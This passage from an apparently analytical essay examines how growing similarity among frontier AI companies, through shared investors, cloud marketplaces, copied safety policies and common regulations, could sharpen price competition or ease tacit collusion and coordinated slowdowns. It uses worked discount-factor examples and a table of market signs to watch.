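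These effects on collusion are small in either direction, and the information available to the investors may matter more. Customers who buy Claude through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The share was 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Private discounts are normally among the hardest deviations to detect, but three of Anthropic's competitors can see many of its terms.

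Google and Amazon could also punish Anthropic by giving it less computing power in a shortage. Anthropic told investors that its cloud suppliers might put their own needs first. Doing so as punishment would cost them marketplace fees and some of the value of their stakes in Anthropic. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

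### Copying safety practices

Companies could become more alike in how they handle risk without changing how they earn money. Amodei's theory of how this happens is the Race to the Top, in which rivals adopt a safety practice after losing recruits over it. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes apply similar pressure, and that people underestimate these effects because nobody organises them.

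He does not name the practices or say how many companies adopted them, and he has an interest in the theory because it justifies building frontier models at Anthropic. The public record partly fits his account. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safety measures to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar one that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025.

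However, governments were also asking for safety policies. Britain requested them from the leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. Rivals may have copied Anthropic, responded to governments or reached the same conclusion from their own research. No independent study seems to have separated these explanations. Researchers could ask people who turned down job offers from AI companies what reasons they gave, and then check whether those companies adopted the practices sooner than others.

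Companies can copy weaker practices too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later cited its competitors' speed as a reason for dropping its promise to pause even if others did not. In both cases the companies were becoming more alike, but this did not necessarily make the public safer. Still, once several companies use similar tests and terms for danger, they have less to negotiate if they want to slow down together.

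### Common rules as focal points

Requiring every company to run the same test before a release can give them a shared rule that they could not agree on themselves. It also makes violations easier to detect, because skipping the test clearly breaks the rule and an outside auditor can report it.

Some common rules already exist. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. In the White House Accord, six companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. The European Union published a voluntary code for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only its safety chapter. Companies that disagree about AI may therefore also disagree about which standards to accept.

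A rule can also become a focal point for restraint that harms the public. In the early 1980s, many US states capped credit card interest rates to protect customers. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found that banks often colluded tacitly by charging exactly the maximum, even where competition should have kept rates lower, because the cap gave them an obvious price to settle on. AI companies could treat a legal minimum the same way. If a law required them to spend 1% of their revenue on people who had lost work to AI, 1% might become the amount that every company offered.

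Reporting rules carry a similar risk. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers actually charged, hoping buyers would find better deals. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard concluded that the published figures had probably helped the suppliers coordinate.

Regulators could reduce this risk by choosing carefully what to publish. Evaluators need to know how much computing power a company uses for training and whether its models pass safety tests, but they don't need to tell its rivals what discounts it gives or when its next model will come out. A joint slowdown, however, requires rivals to know something about each other's progress, and that knowledge can be dangerous while they are still racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competing AI teams, Stuart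 Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that teams took more risks the more they knew about each other's capabilities. A regulator that published progress reports before limiting the race could make it worse.

### When similarity sharpens competition

Most of the changes described so far make restraint easier once companies want it, but they can also lower prices before then. Suppose that one of the two companies in the worked example earns 10 per user from advertising and the other earns nothing. Under competition, the first charges just under 20, because its rival cannot charge less than 20. If the second company also starts earning 10 from advertising, both can afford to charge 10, and competition pushes the price down to 10.

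The same change makes collusion easier. The critical discount factor for an even split falls from 0.84 at a price of 60 to 0.50 at a price of 55, the price both companies now prefer. If both have a discount factor of 0.40, they keep competing and users pay 10 instead of 20. If both have a discount factor of 0.70, they could now share the market evenly at a price of 55, whereas before they could not share it evenly at a high price. Whether they would do so still depends on each expecting the other not to undercut it.

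More similar products can have a different effect. Suppose that 100 customers range evenly from people who only write code to people who only write prose, and that each company's model suits one end of the range. A customer would pay 60 for a perfectly suited model but t less for one made for the opposite kind of work. Each customer costs 20 to serve. If the companies compete, both charge 20 + t.

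| | Specialised models (t = 20) | Similar models (t = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Price under competition | 40 | 24 |
| Each company's profit under competition | 1,000 | 200 |
| Highest common price at which everyone still buys | 50 | 58 |
| Critical discount factor for that price | 0.11 | 0.47 |

When models are similar, a small price cut attracts many more customers, so the companies have more to gain from deviating. With a discount factor of 0.20, they could keep the price at 50 while their models were specialised, but only at 28 once the models were similar. With a discount factor of 0.60, the price they could sustain would instead rise from 50 to 58 as the models became similar.

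Most large companies are probably patient enough to meet these thresholds, so the outcome depends on factors the examples leave out, such as the number of companies. Two companies can become more alike when one enters the other's market, as OpenAI did when it began selling advertising. Entry makes collusion harder by adding a seller to that market. It also increases multi-market contact, but a company can retaliate in its new market only after it has won some business there.

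Companies are likely to compete rather than show restraint while many customers are choosing their first AI service, since each customer may bring years of revenue. The same is true while the best model changes every few months and companies can still raise money to challenge the leader. All these conditions held in 2026. Restraint becomes more likely once most customers have chosen, weaker companies have left the market, and the remaining ones offer much the same service at similar cost. Falling prices today are therefore poor evidence that the same companies will still be competing in five years.

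Companies with equally good models may also race harder, because a small increase in speed can decide who leads. But a lasting tie could make a slowdown easier, since no company would have to give up a lead or accept second place. Whether the racing or the slowdown comes first matters more for safety than for prices, because an accident during the race may do permanent harm, while customers can recover from a few years of high prices.

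### Signs to watch for

Outsiders could look for several signs of whether similarity is sharpening competition or making restraint easier.

| What happens | Suggests competition | Suggests restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Computing becomes cheaper | Prices fall about as fast as costs | Prices stay up while chips stand idle |
| One company raises its price | Rivals keep their old prices and win its customers | Rivals soon match it, although their costs have not risen |
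| Growth in new users slows | Free allowances get larger | Several companies cut their allowances at about the same time |
| A price war breaks out | Prices stay low afterward | Prices soon return to their earlier level |

None of these signs is enough by itself. A shortage of chips can raise every company's price at once, as it may have done in China in early 2026, so spare computing power is the most useful thing to check. If companies have idle chips but none cuts its price to attract more users, competition is probably weak. Outsiders also need to compare prices for models of similar quality.

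### What keeps the companies different

Musk, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders have sold shares in their companies without losing control of them. The companies' finances may become more alike while their leaders continue to disagree about what AI is for.

National loyalties are also likely to last. Zhipu and MiniMax have listed their shares, as SpaceX and Anthropic have, but must still follow Chinese policy. None of the large stakes described above connects an American developer with a Chinese one. The two governments could require similar safety tests, but neither is likely to let the other country's companies buy large stakes in its leading developers.

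Specialised products are a weaker barrier. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, and argued that their contracts make them less likely to switch than consumers, who stay out of habit. But many of these businesses pay by usage without a long commitment, so OpenAI and Google can compete for them whenever their models are good enough.

Competition gives companies a reason to stay different. In the example of coders and writers, each company earns 1,000 under competition when its model is specialised, but only 200 when the models are similar. A company in a price war might therefore return to specialising in the work it does best. Its customers would get a model better suited to them, but its rivals would no longer have to match its prices for other customers.
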